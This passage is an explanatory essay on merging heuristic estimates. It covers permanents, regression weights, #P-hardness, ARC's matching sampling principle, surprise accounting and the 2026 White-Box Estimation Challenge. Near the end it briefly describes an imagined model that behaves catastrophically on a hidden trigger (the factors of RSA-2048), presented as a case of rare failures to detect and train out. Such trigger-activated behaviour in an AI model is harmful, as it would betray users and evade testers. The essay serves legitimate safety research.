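The row shuffles and column shuffles are therefore incomparable reference classes. Specificity favours both over the matrix sum, but gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A range in Kyburg's style would run from 2.5 to 4, which excludes the true value of 2. Collecting data on the overlap wouldn't help, because the only matrix in the overlap is the one we started with.

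### Merging by regression

Linear regression can merge the estimates by finding the weights that minimize the average squared error over many problems. Christiano and colleagues average over matrices whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

For 2×2 matrices we can do this by hand. Over these matrices, the square of the permanent averages 2 and the square of the row estimate averages 1, as does the square of the column estimate. The permanent times either estimate averages 1, and the two estimates multiplied together average ½. If we give both estimates the same weight w, the average squared error is:

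2 − 4w + 3w²

This is lowest when w is 2/3. The two weights then add up to 4/3, so the merge partly adds the estimates together rather than averaging them, because each contains some information that the other lacks.

It also counts some information more than once. Both estimates reflect the sum of all the entries, and each of them passes the accuracy test from the earlier section with the matrix sum as the predictor. Their merge fails that test, because it counts what they share 4/3 times. Including the matrix sum in the regression fixes this, and the best merge becomes:

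row + column − matrix sum + ½

The ½ is there because the matrix sum is a square in the 2×2 case and averages ½ over these matrices, while the permanent averages 0.

| Estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2 |
| Matrix sum − ½ | 1.5 |
| Row or column alone | 1 |
| ⅔ × (row + column) | 0.67 |
| Row + column − matrix sum + ½ | 0.5 |

This merge passes all the accuracy tests, but they concern averages, and individual results can be impossible. Suppose a matrix has a 4 in one corner and zeros elsewhere. Its permanent is 0, and the row and column estimates are both correct. The matrix-sum estimate is ⅛ × 4² = 2, so the merge is 0 + 0 − 2 + ½ = −1.5, which is impossible because a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

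ARC accepts an unreasonable first estimate if the estimator can correct it once someone points out the problem. Christiano and colleagues know of no natural correction here. An estimator could return one fixed number for every matrix without negative entries and use regression for all the others. With suitable numbers, this might pass every accuracy test, but it would ignore all three arguments in the cases where we know the sign.

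### Multiplying instead of adding

For matrices without negative entries, Christiano and colleagues describe a more natural merge:

row × column ÷ matrix sum

We start with the matrix sum, which ignores both rules. Multiplying by row ÷ matrix sum corrects for the rule that the entries must come from different rows, and multiplying by column ÷ matrix sum does the same for columns. In the first example this gives 4 × 2.5 ÷ 4.5, or about 2.2, which is close to the true value of 2, while the regression merge gives 2.5. The result is never negative if the entries aren't, but it is undefined when they are all 0.

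The formula resembles the rule for combining frequencies under conditional independence, in which we multiply the odds for two classes and divide by the odds for everyone. To see why, suppose we pick two cells at random, with replacement, from the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and count the pick as a success if both cells contain a 1.

1. Of the 16 possible picks, 9 are successes. This is the base rate.
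2. Among picks from different rows, half are successes. The same is true of picks from different columns.
3. Suppose that among successes, having different rows is unrelated to having different columns. The success rate for picks with both is then ½ × ½ ÷ 9/16 = 4/9.
4. There are 2! = 2 products in the permanent, so the estimate is 2 × 4/9 = 8/9. The true permanent is 1.

Different rows and different columns correspond to the rash and the fever. The clinic did not know how many patients had both symptoms, so it also had to assume that the symptoms were independent among uninfected patients, which is why its rule used odds. We don't need that assumption because we know how many picks have different rows and different columns.

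This merge never lies strictly between the row and column estimates. When no entry is negative, neither estimate can exceed the matrix sum, because numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. The merge is therefore no higher than the lower estimate. This is sensible if each rule removes a different part of the total, as in the first example.

However, the merge isn't accurate on average. We can check this on the sixteen 2×2 matrices with entries 0 or 1, counting an undefined estimate as 0. The permanent averages 0.5 over these matrices.

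| Merge | Average estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, weights from normal entries | 0.88 | 0.164 |
| Row × column ÷ matrix sum | 0.41 | 0.034 |
| Regression, weights from these 16 matrices | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| Row × column ÷ distinct-cell sum | 0.47 | 0.008 |

The last row uses a modification that Christiano and colleagues suggest. The ordinary matrix sum includes picking the same cell twice, which breaks both rules at once, so the two rules are not quite independent among successes. The distinct-cell sum excludes these picks. The merge then comes closer to passing the accuracy tests but still doesn't pass them exactly.

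Regression's performance in the table also depends on the distribution that supplies its weights. It does worse than either multiplicative merge when the weights come from normal entries, but when they come from the right 16 matrices, it has the correct average and does better than the simple multiplicative merge. Someone with a single matrix therefore has to choose a distribution before using regression. The multiplicative merge doesn't require this choice, which seems a good reason to prefer it when no entry is negative, even though it fails the accuracy tests.

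Neither kind of merge can add information that all the arguments lack. A 10×10 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has a permanent of 1, while one with 1/10 in every cell has a permanent of about 0.0004. Every row and column in both matrices adds up to 1, so each of the three estimates gives the same value for both matrices, and so does any merge of them.

### When the weights are too hard to find

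A formula gives the regression weights for three fixed estimates of the permanent. But Christiano and colleagues show that finding the weights for other problems can be intractable, even with two arguments.

Their example is the average product of n jointly normal variables, each with a mean of 0. The difficulty of this problem matters because any estimate of a calculation's average output has to deal with multiplication. By a theorem that Isserlis published in 1918, the answer for four variables is:

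C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃

Here C₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables, and so on. Each term corresponds to one way of dividing the variables into pairs. This sum is the hafnian of the covariance matrix. Twenty variables have about 655 million pairings, and the number grows so quickly that summing every term soon becomes impractical.

In a heuristic argument, we can add up some of the pairings and presume that the rest sum to zero. Some large sets of pairings are easy to add up. For example, we can split 20 variables into five groups of four and pair variables only within their groups. Each group has three pairings, so multiplying five three-term sums gives the total over 3⁵ = 243 pairings.

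Now suppose that two arguments cover s pairings each, with k pairings in common. If the covariances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the terms for different pairings are uncorrelated, and the best weight for each partial sum is:

s / (s + k)

If the arguments have no pairings in common, both weights are 1 and we add the sums. If they cover exactly the same pairings, both weights are ½ and we average them. Whether to add or average therefore depends on the size of the overlap, which can be extremely hard to count.

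Christiano and colleagues prove that finding it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A count shows whether any solution exists, so a fast method would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof starts from a standard counting problem called #3SAT. We have a list of conditions, such as "x or y or z is true" and "x is false, or y or z is true", and want to know how many ways of setting the variables satisfy all of them. The proof turns this into a question about pairings:

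1. For each place where a variable appears in a condition, create four items that can be paired in two ways. One way stands for "true" and the other for "false".
2. Let the first argument cover the pairings that give each variable the same value wherever it appears. There is one such pairing for every possible setting of the variables.
3. Let the second argument cover the pairings that satisfy every condition, even if a variable is true in one place and false in another. Seven of the eight ways to set three variables satisfy a given condition.
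4. A pairing in both sets is consistent and satisfies every condition, so the size of the overlap is the number of solutions.

In the example with two conditions, the first argument covers 2³ = 8 pairings and the second covers 7² = 49. They have 6 in common, because both conditions hold exactly when y or z is true. The regression weights are about 0.28 and 0.97. With hundreds of variables, each partial sum is still easy to calculate, but the overlap may not be easy to count.

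This result concerns only linear merges, which are weighted sums of the estimates. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other efficient merge would be accurate for both estimates and for itself. They also conjecture that no efficient estimator can do this for all arguments of this kind, even if the arguments come with advice about how to merge them. Each argument would probably need advice about every other one, which for 100 arguments means 4,950 pairs.

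### An approximate merge

We may not need exact weights. We could estimate them by sampling random covariance matrices and measuring how the partial sums vary together, but this can take far too many samples. For example, the square of a product of 20 independent standard normal variables has a mean of 1 but a variance of about 3.5 billion.

Christiano and colleagues instead use an algorithm that draws random pairings from one argument's set and checks how many are also in the other's. It estimates all the overlaps from these samples, then finds the regression weights as if the estimates were exact.

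A merge is approximately accurate for a predictor if the best correction from adding a multiple of that predictor is small compared with the merge. With high probability, the algorithm provably produces a merge that is approximately accurate for each of the original estimates and for the merge itself.

The estimates must not be too nearly redundant. The proof measures redundancy by σ, the smallest singular value of the table of correlations between the estimates, and its upper bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/σ⁴. For two arguments of equal size, σ is 1 minus the share of pairings they have in common. If they share 90%, then 1/σ⁴ is 10,000, and if they share 99%, it is 100 million. If two arguments each had exponentially many pairings and differed in only one, the bound would be exponentially large.

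With only two such arguments, we could drop one and lose almost nothing. This is harder with many arguments, because one estimate may nearly equal a complicated combination of the others. Regression can then require huge weights that almost cancel, so a small mistake in an overlap has a large effect.

Christiano and colleagues believe that ridge regression, a variant that penalises large weights, would remove the dependence on σ, but that the merge might no longer be approximately accurate for itself. This self-accuracy test matters because the other tests allow larger errors when the merge varies more, so an estimate that is mostly noise can pass them. In 2024, ARC did not know how to merge these estimates in general, even approximately, but did not rule out a solution.

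### Work since 2024

Christiano and colleagues also discuss an earlier method for logic circuits that treats merging as a set of constraints. It uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find estimates that meet all the requirements of linearity and respect for proofs. This avoids impossible answers such as negative probabilities, but uninformative arguments can change the estimates. Christiano and colleagues concluded that finding an estimator that merges arguments reasonably remained "an important and difficult open problem".

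ARC then moved towards describing a network's internal values with a single statistical model, such as a normal distribution. Each new argument would improve the model, so there would be no separate estimates to merge. But a normal distribution is too simple to explain everything a network does, and Christiano and colleagues left open what should replace it.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported a method for estimating permanents that competes with sampling when each matrix entry is randomly 1 or −1. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, this case turned out to be trivial because the products in the permanent are all uncorrelated. Random entries of 0 and 1 are harder, and ARC's method for them still does worse than sampling.

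That method multiplies factors one at a time. After each step it simplifies the result, keeping the information most likely to matter when it multiplies in the remaining factors. The same approach estimates the number of solutions to a random #3SAT problem about as well as sampling does, or better. This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns exact counts for every problem, including the hardest.

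These methods avoid merging because they work from the problem itself and take no outside arguments. ARC explains that many of its other algorithms add up terms presumed to be uncorrelated, for which the regression weights are all 1. A trained network may require explanations that overlap in unknown ways, which would make merging necessary again. But in *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director expects the main bottleneck to be finding the explanations in the first place.

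## When the narrowest class is the exact computation

Someone who could run a network on every possible input would not need heuristic arguments or ways to merge them. For a fixed program, that full run is the most specific argument, since it uses every fact that affects the answer. A rule that always prefers the more specific argument therefore requires the whole computation. A circuit with 100 input bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

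Unlike a patient's recovery, the answer already follows from the program's code, so the only thing stopping us from using the narrowest class is the amount of computation it takes.

### Evidence that costs something

The statistician I. J. Good took up the question of why anyone should collect more evidence in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Good proved that looking at free evidence before making a choice never lowers expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcome. The argument goes as follows:

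1. If we choose now, we take the act a with the highest expected utility, E[U(a)].
2. If we look first, we see some result r and take whichever act is best given r. We could still take a, so for every r we expect to do at least as well as a would.
3. Averaged over all the possible results, the expected utility of a is still E[U(a)]. Looking first is therefore at least as good on average.

Suppose someone offers us a bet on the sixth decimal digit of √103. We win £12 if the digit is 5 or more, and lose £10 otherwise. If we treat all ten digits as equally likely, the bet is worth ½ × £12 − ½ × £10 = £1. If we work out the digit first, we bet only when we would win, which is worth ½ × £12 = £6. The calculation is therefore worth £5.

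The theorem no longer applies once the evidence costs something. If the calculation takes an hour that we value at £8, doing it before betting is worth £6 − £8 = −£2, so we should bet without it.

Standard probability theory gives every logical consequence of what we know a probability of 1, so anyone who knows what √103 means should already be certain of the digit. L. J. Savage, a founder of the modern subjective theory, complained in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

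Ian Hacking suggested a remedy the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. A person can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they have never put the two together. Hacking therefore counted anything a person does not yet know to be false as possible. He treated calculation as a way of learning, much like an experiment, that takes effort and provides evidence.

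Step 3 of Good's proof requires an act's present expected utility to equal the average of its later values, and calculations can violate this condition. Someone who conditions on evidence meets it, but not every heuristic estimator does. For the ten events with a probability of ½, the inclusion-exclusion totals became less accurate up to order 3, so anyone who stopped there would have been worse off for using the extra terms, even if computing them took no effort.

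### A budgeted form of specificity

When computation is limited, we can adapt the specificity principle by choosing the estimate with the least expected error among those we can compute within the limit. With no limit, this means choosing the exact computation.

A simpler rule is to use the most detailed estimate that the available computation allows, and some of ARC's methods do roughly this. For example, one of them estimates the chance that a random direction in n dimensions is within 90 degrees of every direction on a randomly chosen list. It uses polynomial approximations of the largest degree d for which nᵈ is no more than the number of samples that the method has to compete with. If n is 100, competing with 10,000 samples allows degree 2, and competing with a million allows degree 3. Approximations of this degree are enough to match sampling when the directions on the list are random.

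The two rules give different answers when added detail is unreliable. The hospital's most specific recovery rate comes from its 10 matching patients, but shrinkage gives a lower expected error with almost no extra computation.

The budgeted rule is harder to apply, because we need to know how large each estimate's error is likely to be. To find that, we have to choose a class of problems and average the error over it, as in the accuracy tests for estimators. Working out which estimate is best also takes computation, and at some point we have to rely on past experience with similar problems.

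### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC proposed a standard for judging estimators at a given budget, which it calls the matching sampling principle. It is a conjecture with these parts:

- For every network architecture, meaning the design of a network before anyone sets its weights, there is an estimator.
- For every setting of the weights, there is an explanation of the network's structure that the estimator can use. Its length is at most a fixed multiple of the number of weights.
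- For any tolerance ε, the estimator takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error, averaged over randomly chosen questions about the network, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output. This is the expected squared error of 1/ε² random samples.
- The estimator is "mechanistic".

If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator has to do as well as 10,000 samples in roughly the time they would take.

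The principle is only a claim that an explanation exists. ARC also has a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If that doubled the training time, ARC would consider it a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivial, because random sampling would satisfy it. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the network's structure, while sampling generalises from examples. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic estimator avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, though it admits this is not entirely correct. For example, quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which use evenly spread inputs, can also avoid randomness. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie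 and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods often outperform random sampling but are not mechanistic.

Hilton and colleagues had hoped to find a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". The squared error of sampling after n samples is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over every n is a multiple of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which would mean outperforming sampling by a logarithmic factor. Researchers could then have searched for estimators with a finite sum, a purely formal property that suits AI systems better than an informal term.

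They found such estimators for several problems, including random logic formulas. But an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to one formal version of the conjecture, and ARC verified it with the proof-checking program Lean. The general conjecture is very likely false. The matching sampling principle is unaffected, because it only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling.

### One hundred checked inputs

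ARC explains what it means by "mechanistic" with a variation on the earlier case in which 100 checked inputs all return 1. Here there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the only available explanation suggests an average output of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while ARC's estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20 input bits.

If the inputs are random and each output can only be 0 or 1, getting 1 on 100 inputs in a row is very strong evidence that the answer is near 1. A network that returned 1 for 97% of inputs would have about a 5% chance of doing this, and one that returned 1 for half of them would have a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰. This argument doesn't require any understanding of how the network works.

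The argument for 100/2ⁿ is still that the sample doesn't explain the 1s. Adopting the sample average would hide the inadequacy of the estimator's explanation, whereas the gap between 0.0001 and 1 makes it obvious. ARC expects an estimator that can match sampling by deduction to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure.

The budgeted rule selects the sample's answer, 1. Under the matching sampling principle, 100/2ⁿ isn't a good final answer either. If the network always returns 1, its output has no variance, so the principle allows no error, and the estimator has to receive an explanation good enough to produce exactly 1.

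### Checking half of 1,024 outputs

A mechanistic estimator can still run the network, as long as it doesn't assume that the inputs it checks are representative. In another of ARC's examples, a circuit has 100 input bits, but only the first 10 affect the output. The outputs for the 1,024 possible settings of those 10 bits are effectively coin flips. The explanation includes the fact that only 10 bits matter but not the share of 1s, which is due to chance, so the estimator has to find that share by checking the settings.

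Suppose there is time for only 512 checks. The estimator adds up the 512 outputs it has found and counts each of the others as ½. A fair coin flip has a variance of ¼, so the expected squared error of the estimated average is:

512 × ¼ / 1,024² ≈ 0.00012

For 512 random samples, it is ¼ / 512, or about 0.00049, which is four times as large.

Part of the improvement comes from never checking the same setting twice. If we avoided repeats but used the average of the checked outputs as the estimate for all 1,024 settings, the error would be about 0.00024. Counting the unchecked outputs as ½ halves the error again. This is a form of shrinkage that gives equal weight to the checked average and the default.

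The estimator's advantage is smallest when it can check exactly half the settings:

| Settings checked or samples taken | Estimator's squared error | Sampling's squared error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.00023 | 0.0039 | 17 |
| 512 | 0.00012 | 0.00049 | 4 |
| 960 | 0.000015 | 0.00026 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.00024 | |

Examples like this are why ARC aims, in general, only to match sampling. When a network's behaviour is partly accidental, an estimator has to check the accidents one at a time.

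The estimator's advantage depends on the outputs behaving like coin flips. If only 30% of them were 1s, the estimator would return about 40% after 512 checks, while sampling would return about 30%. But the share of heads in 1,024 coin flips has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, so 30% would be almost impossible by chance. ARC would conclude that the circuit has structure that the explanation left out.

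### A price on detail

Finding such explanations is difficult even for tiny trained networks. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models ARC has studied most take a short list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of a model's accuracy as an explanation of the model.

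ARC judges these explanations partly by surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly predicting a coin flip. The total is the surprise of everything the explanation checks, plus any surprise that remains about the model's accuracy given the explanation. An extra detail is worth including only if it removes more surprise than it adds, much as the AIC adds a penalty for every number estimated from data. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the model.

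The simplest model ARC analyses has 10 parameters, takes two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its answer depends on the difference between two outputs, which follows a simple linear formula in each of six regions. The total surprise is about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
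| Which of two coefficients is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That two coefficients are equal to within 1 part in 2¹¹, in two regions | 22 |
| What is still surprising about the accuracy | About 0 |

If we had no explanation and treated each answer as a coin flip, 1,000 correct answers would amount to 1,000 bits. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation. The estimate took only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

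This analysis checks every region, which is nearly the exact computation. ARC accepts this for such a small model but not for much deeper ones, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise of checking them all would far exceed the number of bits in the model's weights. So an exhaustive calculation can give a perfect estimate and still be a poor explanation under surprise accounting.

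For a model with 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and did about as well as sampling. It has not managed this for a model with 432 parameters, which takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Researchers worked out approximately what five of its 16 hidden units do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used the same idea to build a 99% accurate model by hand.

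But most of the other 11 units have dense connections that the researchers could not explain, and their approximations have larger errors for more complex units. They partly understand the model but have no estimate of its accuracy that competes with sampling. The Alignment Research Center says producing one would be a major research breakthrough. For now, the best way to find out how accurate this model is is to run it on random lists.

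### Rare failures

Sampling is much less useful for low probability estimation, which means estimating the probability of very rare events. If an event has probability p, the expected squared error of an estimate from n samples is p(1 − p)/n, while the squared error of always answering 0 is p². Sampling is therefore better only when n is greater than (1 − p)/p, or roughly 1/p. For a one-in-a-billion event, answering 0 has a lower expected squared error than estimating from a million samples.

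That answer doesn't help someone decide whether a network is safe to release, so the budgeted rule also needs a suitable measure of error. Squared error barely distinguishes a probability of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻¹⁸. But if a network runs a billion times, 10⁻⁶ means about a thousand failures and 10⁻¹⁸ almost certainly none. A measure based on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability would reflect this difference.

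ARC wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour even when nobody has an example of it. ARC imagines, for example, a model that behaves catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knows how to factorise. No tester could write down the input that triggers the failure, but ARC would still want to train the behaviour out of the model.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

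The 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge compared detailed estimates with sampling on a fixed computing budget. Contestants wrote programs that took the weights of a random network and estimated the average value of each unit. AIcrowd scored each program by multiplying its squared error on the last layer by the share of the budget it used, subject to a minimum share. Doubling the number of samples halves the squared error but doubles the computation, so above the minimum, ordinary sampling scores about the same at any sample size. The rules allowed any method, but the Alignment Research Center strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

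The Phase 1 results did not support this. The networks had 32 layers of 256 units, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one entry that ran every network on the same evenly spread set of inputs and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling.

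jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, reports that the most notable new mechanistic entry used a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants. It had about half the error of the full fourth-order method and used roughly 1/200 as much computation. But its error was still about eight times that of evenly spread inputs. Another contestant found that adding some of the third-order corrections could make an estimate worse than one based only on means and covariances.

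The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted methods that improved its understanding as well as methods with low scores. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, separate prizes would go to the methods that improved its understanding most, and it was less interested in those that relied heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants. This makes sense if the aim is to learn something that might carry over to trained networks.

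For Phase 2, the organisers chose wider and shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the error grows with this ratio as Wu and colleagues conjectured, a third-order method should be about 500 times more accurate on the new networks.

The change had the intended effect. 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, describes a cumulant propagation entry that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September and scored roughly 200 times better than sampling. AIcrowd based the final ranking on new networks, so the public scores were provisional. The entry's successive versions show how much each kind of detail helped:

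| Version | Squared error | Share of budget | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means and covariances | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 2%, charged as 10% | 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ |
| With third-order cumulants | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 2.22 × 10⁻⁸ |
| With approximate fourth-order cumulants | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% | 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Final version, with compression and faster multiplication | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% | 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

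The third-order algorithm from Wu and colleagues' paper would have taken 3.7 times the budget, and the grader replaced any estimate that went over budget with zeros, so 504aldo had to reorganise the calculation to fit. The approximate fourth-order terms needed only one extra number per layer. Calculating their main part exactly would have reduced the error by another 9%, but would have used between half and all of the budget.

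Keeping 64 components of one leftover term instead of 16 took more computation and slightly increased the error. The final version left three-quarters of the budget unused because none of the refinements tried reduced the error enough to justify the extra computation.
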